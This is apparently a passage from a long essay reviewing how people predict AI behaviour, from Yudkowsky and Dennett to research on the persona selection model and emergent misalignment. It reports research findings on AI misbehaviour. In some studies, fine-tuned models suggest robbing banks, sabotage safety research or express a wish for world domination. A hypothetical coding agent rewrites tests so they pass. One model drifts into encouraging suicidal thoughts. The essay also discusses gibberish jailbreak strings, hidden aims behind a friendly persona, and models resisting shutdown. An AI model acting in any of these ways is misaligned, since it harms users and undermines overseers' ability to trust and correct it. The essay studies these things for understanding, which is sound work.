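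A more recent experiment, reported in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026), bears directly on prediction. In it, 327 German-speaking students watched scenes of conversations with a chatbot. In one scene, Hannah asks the chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open, and it says another 30 minutes. She gets her lunch in one version and finds the doors locked in the other. In both versions she then tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria", in the same neutral voice.

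Across all six scenes, students answered that the chatbot took the final remark as sarcastic 35.8 per cent of the time when its help had turned out to be useless, compared with 1.4 per cent when its help had worked. Hannah's chatbot received identical words in both versions and had no way of knowing about the doors, so the difference must come from what the students knew. Earlier studies found the same mistake when people judged other people. Petrasch and Jucks did not include a human listener for comparison, so we can't tell whether students make this mistake more or less often with a chatbot than with a person. However, most answers were not a definite "yes", and students predicted a reply that fitted the sarcasm, such as an apology, in only 17.7 per cent of answers.

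### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument against projecting ourselves onto AI comes from Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It has four steps.

1. Human brains share a design. Suppose that a complex piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and that half the population has each one. Then only 1 person in 1,024 has all ten, and the machinery does almost nobody any good. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only out of genes that nearly everyone already has, so people differ in the details and share the main parts.
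2. People predict others by consulting their own brains, and this works because the brain doing the predicting resembles the one it predicts.
3. Possible AIs vary far more than people do. On a map of all possible minds, humans would fill a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. Two AI designs might be less alike "than you are to a petunia".
4. So our own brains are not a reliable guide to an arbitrary AI.

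We know that a friend can be angry when we are cheerful, and we can allow for the difference. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, Yudkowsky argues that a brain is far too complicated for anyone to model neuron by neuron, so we can adjust for the friend's anger only because our own brain already contains the machinery for being angry.

Yudkowsky illustrates this mistake with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist considered the insect's tastes. He thinks the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that didn't depend on who was looking.

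Someone who is shown this mistake may repeat it one step further back. The artist might answer that advanced aliens would discover that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell, and would re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want that change, so the answer still assumes the human preference. Someone might make the same mistake about AI by saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that cruelty is wrong and therefore stop being cruel. Perhaps it would, but the claim that it would stop needs its own argument, because knowing what people call wrong is different from caring about it.

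People can still imagine a nonhuman mind as having human limits when they believe it has none. In 1996 Justin Barrett and Frank Keil questioned people who firmly believed that God can be everywhere and attend to everything at once. When they retold stories about God saving someone from drowning, they often described a being in one place who finished one job before starting another. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same kind of error, though less often.

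### Kasparov and the pawn

Knowing that a computer isn't human can lead to a different error, mechanomorphism, which is expecting it to act like a stereotypical machine. (*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) notes that psychologists have also used the word for treating people as machines.) The best example is in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

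In 1989, when two leading grandmasters had already lost to programs, an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that chess took intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. Language models now do both, though the quality of their novels is debatable.

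In the first game of his February 1996 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov saw the computer push a pawn to a square where he could easily take it, with no obvious way of winning it back. He thought this "a wonderful and extremely human move". In its position he might have played it himself, because it weakened the opposing pawns and exposed the king, but he had believed that computers couldn't recognise such long-term effects. He lost the game, and later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would regain the pawn six moves later, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice.

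Kasparov was right that Deep Blue lacked his feel for a position, but he wrongly concluded that it couldn't find the moves he found by feel. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as anthropomorphism with an extra step, since it assumes that chess can only be played the human way and that a machine must therefore play like a human with something missing. They compare it to expecting a robot arm to fail like a human arm with no blood in it.

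Thinking about how the machine worked did help Kasparov. For the rest of the 1996 match, he avoided giving Deep Blue anything concrete to calculate towards, such as a piece to win or a king to attack, because he had noticed that it played aimlessly without a target. He won the match by three games to one, with two draws. He guessed that he could beat computers for a few more years, but he lost the rematch in 1997. His knowledge of the 1996 program's habits was a poor basis for predicting how it would play after another year of work and on faster hardware.

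Both errors are common in stories about AI, sometimes in the same story. The machines in *The Matrix* are stereotypically cold and logical, yet human beings disgust them. The same errors appear in predictions. The idea that AIs will resent working without pay assumes they have human feelings. The idea that a highly capable AI will wreck things by taking an order too literally assumes a machine that runs without understanding, but a system that good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, reject both arguments. They worry about an AI that understands what people want and doesn't care.

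### Possible minds and trained minds

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the word "arbitrary". English letters can form nearly 12 million five-letter strings, and about 13,000 of them, or one in 900, are in word-game dictionaries. Yet almost every five-letter string in a newspaper is a word, because journalists don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either, so knowing how many minds are possible doesn't help us much to predict which ones they will build.

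The philosopher Colin Allen made a related point, though he wasn't discussing anthropomorphism, in a 2012 reply printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the chapter. He observed that engineers, like evolution, work by modifying inherited designs, and that they start from the platforms available to them as well as from a goal. He wrote that we need to know which engineering paths people are actually following to judge the risks of AI.

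The main approach to building AI today starts with training a model to predict human text, which Yudkowsky could hardly have assumed in 2006. Such training gives some reason to expect human-like results, just as training on amateurs' games made the chess program Maia play more like an amateur. Some researchers go further and argue that language models learn much as the brain's cortex does and aren't alien at all. There is also evidence that assistants draw on human characters in their training text. The third step of Yudkowsky's argument supports the fourth much less well if we replace "an arbitrary AI" with "an assistant trained on human writing".

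It doesn't follow that the motives are human too. Suppose the next line of a novel is a furious reply. One predictor might get it right by going through something like anger, and another by working out what angry people tend to write. If both give the line the same probability, pre-training penalises them equally, so the penalty by itself can't favour the angry one. Yudkowsky has answered the point about human data in a similar way, arguing that an alien who studied all our writing would learn a great deal about what people are like inside without becoming like them. Capraro likewise warns against inferring similar thinking from similar language.

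A difference in motive matters for prediction only when it changes behaviour. Someone watching a film can predict the next scene by thinking of an actor who plays a doctor as a real doctor, but that assumption would fail if someone had a real heart attack and needed the actor's help. Similarly, we can predict an assistant's behaviour from the human role it plays while its situation resembles those in its training, but we should be less confident when it has powers or opportunities that no person in the training text had.

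Yudkowsky's alternative to projection was to design a system from parts we understand. Engineers can design a particular bridge this way and be sure it will hold 30 tons, even though nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure will. Language models don't give us this assurance, because nobody fully understands what training has put into their parameters. Over the last twenty years, his argument has weakened in one respect, because language models are trained on human data, but his worry about understanding mostly still applies.

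### Predicting from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict a system without assuming that it resembles us inside. He distinguished three approaches, which he called stances:

- **The physical stance** uses the laws of physics. It works on anything in principle, but nobody could predict a chess program's next move by following the electrons.
- **The design stance** uses knowledge of what the system is built to do. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because we set it for seven, and needn't know what is inside.
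- **The intentional stance** treats the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett reported hearing a chess programmer complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know before playing against it, although no line of the program stated this. The tendency emerged from everything else the program did. Dennett holds that if attributing a belief to a system reliably predicts its behaviour, that is all it takes for the system to have it. Many philosophers disagree, but we can predict behaviour by attributing beliefs without settling that question.

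The intentional stance works well on Deep Blue. If Deep Blue can give checkmate in one move, it will, and we can predict this without a theory of its search. The stance helps much less when several moves are about equally good, or when we can't find the best move ourselves. The stance should also work on an AI agent with a clear and limited job. An agent asked for the cheapest flight from Leeds to Rome will probably compare fares, whether or not its idea of "cheap" is like ours.

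Predicting an AI's behaviour from its assumed goal fails when we get the goal wrong. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. Its users assume it is trying to write working software, and almost everything it does fits that assumption, because working software usually passes. Then it meets a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent that aims to write working software would report the fault, while one that aims to pass the tests might rewrite the test. Months of good behaviour would not have shown which aim it had. This method also doesn't tell us what an AI ought to want when its training and its stated purpose differ. People tend to fill that gap with what they would want, and so go back to imagining themselves in the machine's place without noticing.

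The method also depends on the system being reasonably rational. The reversal curse violates this condition, since a rational agent that knew a fact in one direction would also know it in the other. A model that refuses to help a burglar in English but helps him in Zulu violates it too, because no simple set of goals would explain both answers. Dennett advised switching to the design stance in such cases, which for a language model means looking at how it was trained.

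### Familiar names for unfamiliar ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued in 2023 that trying to predict an AI much as we predict a person could fail even if researchers could look inside it and put a correct human name on each of its ideas.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the premise that an idea gets its meaning from the rest of the mind around it. A coffee cup means much the same to two people because both have hands, get thirsty and have burned their tongues. Each can therefore use their own idea of a cup as a twin of the other's, to work out what the other is likely to do with one. He calls this "gemini modeling", after the Latin for twins. If an AI's abilities come from sources that people don't share, the mind around its ideas is unfamiliar, and a person who treats their own ideas as twins of the AI's will predict the wrong consequences.

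For example, researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the coding agent completes a task, and label it "finished". A human programmer connects finished work with what the customer needs and with the embarrassment of a crash. In the agent, the same idea might be connected only with passing the tests. If so, the label would be correct every time researchers checked it, but it would still mislead them about what the agent would do next.

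Observing the system for a long time only partly solves this problem. We can learn patterns in its behaviour from outside, but Benson-Tilsen expects these to break when the AI begins to use its abilities in a new kind of situation. We can predict how another person will act in a new situation because we have our own version of whatever drives them, whereas with an unfamiliar mind we would have only its past behaviour to go on.

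He allows for exceptions where something outside the mind constrains what it does, such as the rules of proof, law or negotiation. A valid proof follows from its assumptions no matter who finds it, so mathematicians can check an AI's proof without knowing how the AI came up with the idea. He also concedes that his reasoning might be entirely wrong, and that some minds may work very differently from ours and still be easy to understand.

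Benson-Tilsen also warns that people who think they have stopped projecting may still be doing it. Someone who no longer expects a machine to feel fear may still assume that it makes a rough plan first and then fills in the details. That is a safer guess, because planning this way has practical advantages for many kinds of mind. But people also plan this way, and to someone who has only known human minds, it probably seems more universal than it is.

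How far this applies to language models depends on how unfamiliar the sources of their abilities are, which seems to vary by ability. A poet could have recognised how Claude planned its rhymes, but a teacher who knew only that Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing "addition" would have expected it to make a schoolchild's mistakes.

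## Does human psychology predict AI assistants after all?

Readers can predict what Hamlet will do by thinking about his character, although he has no brain. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that people can predict AI assistants in much the same way. On their account, an assistant is a character that a language model simulates, and the character can have a fairly human psychology even if the model works nothing like a brain.

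### The Assistant as a character

A model can't predict a story well without keeping track of what the people in it want. In one story that the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Pre-training text contains the words of a vast number of real people, along with fictional heroes, villains and robots, so a model that learns to predict it learns to simulate many personas.

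A pre-trained model can already act as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model predicts what the assistant would write next. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues encouraged helpful answers by placing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

According to Marks and colleagues, post-training changes what this character is like, but the language model is still simulating a character. They call the character the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we would to Linda or David.

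Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that language models learn to represent the beliefs and aims of the people who produce text, and the pseudonymous writer janus described the models as simulators. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot's conversation to role play. Marks and colleagues named the theory the persona selection model, collected the evidence for it and asked how much it leaves out.

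### What sort of character would write this?

The theory is most useful for predicting the effects of training. When developers train a model to give a certain reply to a certain input, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would reply that way. They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character.

Pre-training leaves the model with many possible versions of the Assistant, some more probable than others. Each training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of the versions that would have produced it and lowering the probability of the rest.

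A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can work. Suppose that the model starts with a 1 per cent chance that the Assistant is malicious and a 99 per cent chance that it is honest. A malicious programmer would slip a security hole into half of their answers, while an honest one would do so by accident in 1 per cent. After one training example with a hole that nobody asked for, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to:

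(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34 per cent

A second example raises the chance of malice to 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class on computer security, an honest programmer would be just as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the chance of malice would stay at 1 per cent however many examples the model saw.

Real training adjusts parameters a little at a time and doesn't follow this formula exactly. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which post-training only updates these probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

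### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example, which experts had failed to foresee. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it a short round of further training) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the training code was secure or when the requests gave an educational reason for insecure code.

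The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked it 44 questions that might bring out harmful answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The paper also describes work by Edward Turner and colleagues, in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time.

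Misalignment can appear even when only some of the training data is bad. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, though with code it took 75 per cent. The damage was also easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score of the insecure-code model down to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5 per cent, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

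Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and it became misaligned in several subjects. The bad answers might have contained traces of a malicious writer for a model to copy, because the OpenAI team had asked a model to be wrong to produce them, whereas a reward is only a number and doesn't describe a character. The written reasoning of o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. This suggests that pre-training had already given the model such a character, and that the reward only made it more likely.

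Asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts removes much of the effect, as the calculation above would suggest. In 2025 two groups, led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan, reported that models trained on undesirable outputs generalised less badly when the prompts explicitly requested those outputs, a technique now called inoculation prompting. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, describes a case from the company's own research in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. That desire did not appear when the training prompts asked Claude to cheat. The summary compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

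The theory is less useful for predicting how far a bad habit will spread. When OpenAI's researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive but scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment. One could say that the model may have learned to simulate a lazy programmer instead of a malicious one, but nobody could have been sure in advance which character the training would bring out.

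In some cases, there is less choice about which kind of person to compare a model with. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of American states as 38. People in the 1880s used those bird names, which hardly anyone uses today, and the United States had 38 states for most of that decade.

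### Looking for the character inside the model

If training selects characters that a model has already learned, researchers should be able to find traces of those characters inside it. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked out the features that had become more active in the misaligned versions, then increased or reduced each one to see how the model's behaviour changed.

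Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. It also worked as an early warning, because it was already more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad and the misalignment test still gave a score of zero.

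In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose parameters are public. Increasing a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

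Most of the other features in the OpenAI study related to sarcasm or fiction. No single feature reproduced any misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour. The "toxic persona" feature, for example, led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. A misaligned model therefore seems to be a mixture of several characters, and its behaviour is harder to predict than one would expect from the label "toxic".

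Researchers can also look for a trait directly, by calculating what they call a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for models that had not yet had any post-training:

1. They had the model write about a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and then about a harmless version of the character.
2. They averaged the model's internal values over each set of texts.
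3. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a list of numbers that represents a direction, from harmless towards evil.

Adding a multiple of this list of numbers to the model's internal values while it writes makes its output more evil, and subtracting a multiple makes it less evil.

The researchers repeated the calculation at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely appeared by the end. Vectors from early pre-training could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them. But the earliest vectors were rough, and the rest of pre-training refined them. Their similarity to the final versions was only about 0.3, on a scale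 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The Assistant itself also has a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models to play 275 roles and collected up to 1,200 answers for each role. The main way the models' internal values varied between roles was much the same in all three. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were at the other. The models' normal behaviour as an assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

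Pre-trained models already had a similar direction, which made them write more like helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Post-training apparently placed the Assistant within a range of characters the model had learned in pre-training. Representations of emotion may also come from pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content is as easy to detect in the internal values of pre-trained models as in those of finished assistants.

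Lu and colleagues found that coding and other practical tasks kept models close to their usual Assistant persona, but that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, made them drift away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far its internal activations could move away from the Assistant persona reduced the harm. Someone who has only seen an assistant write code should therefore be cautious about predicting how it will treat a person in distress.

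This evidence shows that post-training reuses much of what pre-training taught, but it doesn't show that post-training does nothing else. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case features that post-training created would be under-represented in the evidence. Some new features appear, often connected with refusing requests, though in one study they made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

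Having the right character available isn't enough to produce good behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned about a desired persona from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, they scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the persona's values, compared with 49.3 per cent for ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training.

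### Mistakes that no character would make

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't fit any plausible character. Models that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, but began its answer with "No", then took that back and apologised. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of apparent gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests.

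Marks and colleagues reply that a character's mistakes can come from its author's limits. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know the real boiling point. Similarly, a language model may simulate a competent Assistant but be unable to compare the two decimals correctly.

They explain the answer about 3 + 5 as the result of a conflict. The model has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it tends to say "No" to very simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because these are often tricks. A human actor given contradictory stage directions might perform just as oddly.

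The search selected gibberish strings that made the Assistant's answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". A character who has started to comply will probably carry on, so the theory can explain the rest of the answer, but not why gibberish produces those opening words. Marks and colleagues attribute that to a fault in the language model, and compare it to changing a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk.

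These replies are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. If human-like behaviour shows the Assistant's character and any other behaviour shows a fault in the simulation, no behaviour could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues do say that text would count against it if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the numbers that characters mention. Such text would be difficult to recognise without already knowing its purpose.

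One reader of the post made a similar complaint about emergent misalignment. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If the training had left the model harmless, supporters of the theory could have said it had learned to simulate a careless but decent programmer. A co-author replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. The model only had to fill in a few missing lines, which always contained a security hole. About one example in six gave every user of the computer full access to a file, though nobody had asked for that. The reply makes the theory's explanation more convincing, but the reader was right that successful predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

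The theory does make some predictions. Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train one copy to say that it doesn't know what they are, which is a lie, and another to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues expect the first kind of training to produce an Assistant that is more willing to lie. Researchers could test both copies on unrelated subjects, and if the first didn't lie more often, that would be evidence against the theory. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues ran a similar test by adding more descriptions of AIs to a model's pre-training text. The finished assistant behaved worse when the descriptions were of bad behaviour and better when they were of good behaviour.

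For everyday predictions, the theory implies that human psychology should be a fair guide to what an assistant will try to do, but a poor guide to whether it will succeed. A user can reasonably expect an assistant that has been honest about its mistakes in one task to be honest in the next, but can't reasonably infer from its skill at calculus that it can tell which of two decimals is larger.

### Is anyone behind the mask?

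Even if the Assistant is a character, other things could influence what the system does. Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their theory is and describe a range of views about where the system's aims come from.

| View | Source of the system's aims | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the model simulates | Yes, apart from faults and simple filters |
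| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
| Masked shoggoth | The language model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No |

A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling mask that stands for the friendly Assistant. If this view is right, an assistant could behave well for years and then pursue aims that nobody had suspected. On the operating-system view, a language model has no plans for the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have no plans for us.

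The router view is less dramatic, but if it is right, an assistant's behaviour could still be hard to interpret. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate a character, Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might normally simulate Alice but switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know the results. In the second case, the system as a whole is deceptive, but a search for signs of a lying character might find none.

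A model might also simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is only one of the characters. If the story were about a helpful machine that slowly becomes corrupt, the Assistant would turn bad because the plot required it, without ever having planned to. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that some features connected with narrative pull a model's internal values away from the Assistant and towards role-playing characters. This suggests some tension inside the model between telling stories and being the Assistant, though it doesn't show that a plot is in control.

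### The coin that came up heads

Marks and colleagues gave finished models text that wasn't laid out as a conversation. When they entered only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. A pre-trained model might do the same. This is some evidence against the shoggoth idea, because we might expect a model with its own aims to show them when it isn't playing the Assistant.

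In another test, with a more surprising result, the researchers wrote a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it comes up heads, the Assistant will have to work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if it comes up tails, it will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the outcome of the flip, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

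The researchers made 50 versions of the message, using five tasks the Assistant likes and five it dislikes, and swapping heads and tails. The finished model consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the pre-trained version usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

A neutral simulator should give a coin flip the same odds whatever the Assistant wants. The model was also continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so it wasn't just expressing a preference in character. The result counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a finished assistant is still purely a predictor of text.

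We can conclude little else from the numbers, because three explanations fit them. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the language model has acquired its own preferences, which happen to match the Assistant's. Supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread into everything the model writes. A third possibility is that the model has learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

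### What more reward training could change

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from rewards alone, shows that a system can pursue a goal skilfully without drawing on human characters. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why today's assistants probably still draw on them. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. Second, a model that can already simulate people with goals can easily act like a helpful person, so training is likely to reuse that ability instead of building a new one. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for running, swimming and flying.

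The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of encryption, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this reason to weaken as companies do more post-training. The second reason might also weaken if companies train models for work that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

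Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their theory had become worse at predicting behaviour. This is only an impression, from people who already found the theory useful. They think the theory could plausibly hold up or become much less useful. There is already some evidence that reward training makes models seek reward for its own sake.

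More reward training could make the Assistant unfamiliar without replacing it. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper both evolved from the forelimb of a common ancestor, but we couldn't tell from studying the ancestor that one of its descendants flies. The Assistant originated in human characters, but it could likewise change until human psychology no longer predicted its behaviour.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* applies this worry to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). It accepts the theory as roughly true of today's assistants. But pre-training text contains no real example of a kind superintelligence, so a model that became superintelligent through reward training would have to extrapolate. The essay argues that the model's values would then develop differently from those of people who became more intelligent by means they approved of, because models and people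 learn differently.

One reader replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another expected that the motives training had already strengthened would persist as the model became more capable. On that view, the greater danger is a persona that was only pretending to be good and stops pretending when it has enough power. Both sides expect character to matter, but they disagree about how far it will keep guiding models as they become more capable.

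### One character, many copies

Human psychology is also based on people who each have one body and one continuous life. An assistant can run as thousands of copies and starts most sessions with no memory of earlier ones, so a human character in its position would have to decide what counts as itself. Very little human writing describes how to do that.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that what a model is told about its identity affects which interventions it resists and whether it prefers to have more copies of itself. For example, a model that identifies with its parameters might object to someone deleting them but not to the end of a conversation, while one that identifies with the conversation might do the opposite. The paper also describes work by Douglas and colleagues, who argue that changing what a model counts as part of itself can alter its behaviour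 as much as changing its goals.

Some people suspect that a human-like identity would be unstable in such a system because it contradicts the system's real situation, and that the model might drop it for one that makes more sense. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes a relevant experiment. The experimenter gave five models descriptions of what they were, such as a set of parameters, a single conversation or a lasting character. Some descriptions were coherent, and others contained deliberate contradictions. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. The experiment produced 29,400 ratings over 4,200 trials.

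On average, models preferred every coherent identity to its contradictory counterpart. But models that started with a contradictory identity often preferred to keep it, giving it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons.

GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect, since they always preferred the identity they had been given. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them but sometimes found reasons to keep the identity. In one case it concluded that someone had planted the contradictions as a test and considered only the rest of the description.

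People also hold on to incoherent beliefs about themselves, so this tendency is rather human. But the experiment used ratings given in a single reply, so it doesn't show whether an identity would survive months of work or another round of training. It also gives little support to the idea that a model will soon abandon an identity because it is incoherent. To predict whether an assistant will resist a shutdown, it may be more useful to find out what identity its training and instructions give it than to ask how a person would feel about dying.

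## How accurately do people predict AI behaviour, and which methods do better?

Philosophers and engineers argued about how people should predict machines long before anyone measured how well people do it. In experiments since then, people have mostly applied to machines the expectations that work for other people, and their errors follow a pattern.

In an early example, *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) discussed image-recognition programs that had learned a standard set of 1,000 labels. The set had more than 100 dog breeds but no label for a plain "dog", so a program given a picture of an unfamiliar dog would name a breed anyway. A person who says "Chesapeake Bay retriever" usually knows something about retrievers, so the answer suggested expertise that the program lacked.

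### What people infer from one right answer

Someone who can answer a college physics question can almost certainly do simple sums. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, covering 79 kinds of task.

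For most random pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right, since a right answer about a television sitcom is no evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose pairs for later rounds. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

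A hypothetical example from the paper shows how a more capable model could do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. They assume the second can do any calculus, so if they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

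To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction with a formula:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability people give that it will answer correctly. The weight α is larger when mistakes are more serious. It is 1 for someone who would use the model whenever they were at least 50 per cent sure it was right, and 99 for someone who needed to be 99 per cent sure.

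With α, the weight on wrong answers, set to 1, GPT-4 had the highest average score of eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a weak model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest (0.466). With α set to 99, Alpaca had the highest score (0.392) and GPT-4 the lowest (0.379), because the score then depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca about 61 per cent.

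That difference is tiny and comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT used in place of people, so it is weak evidence that better models are riskier to rely on. More importantly, people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, although GPT-4 made far fewer. In one real case, Llama 2 correctly worked out how much of its extra income a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong.

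*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence that they weren't. Seeing more of a system's answers may therefore not be enough to correct the assumption.

### Predicting what a model will choose

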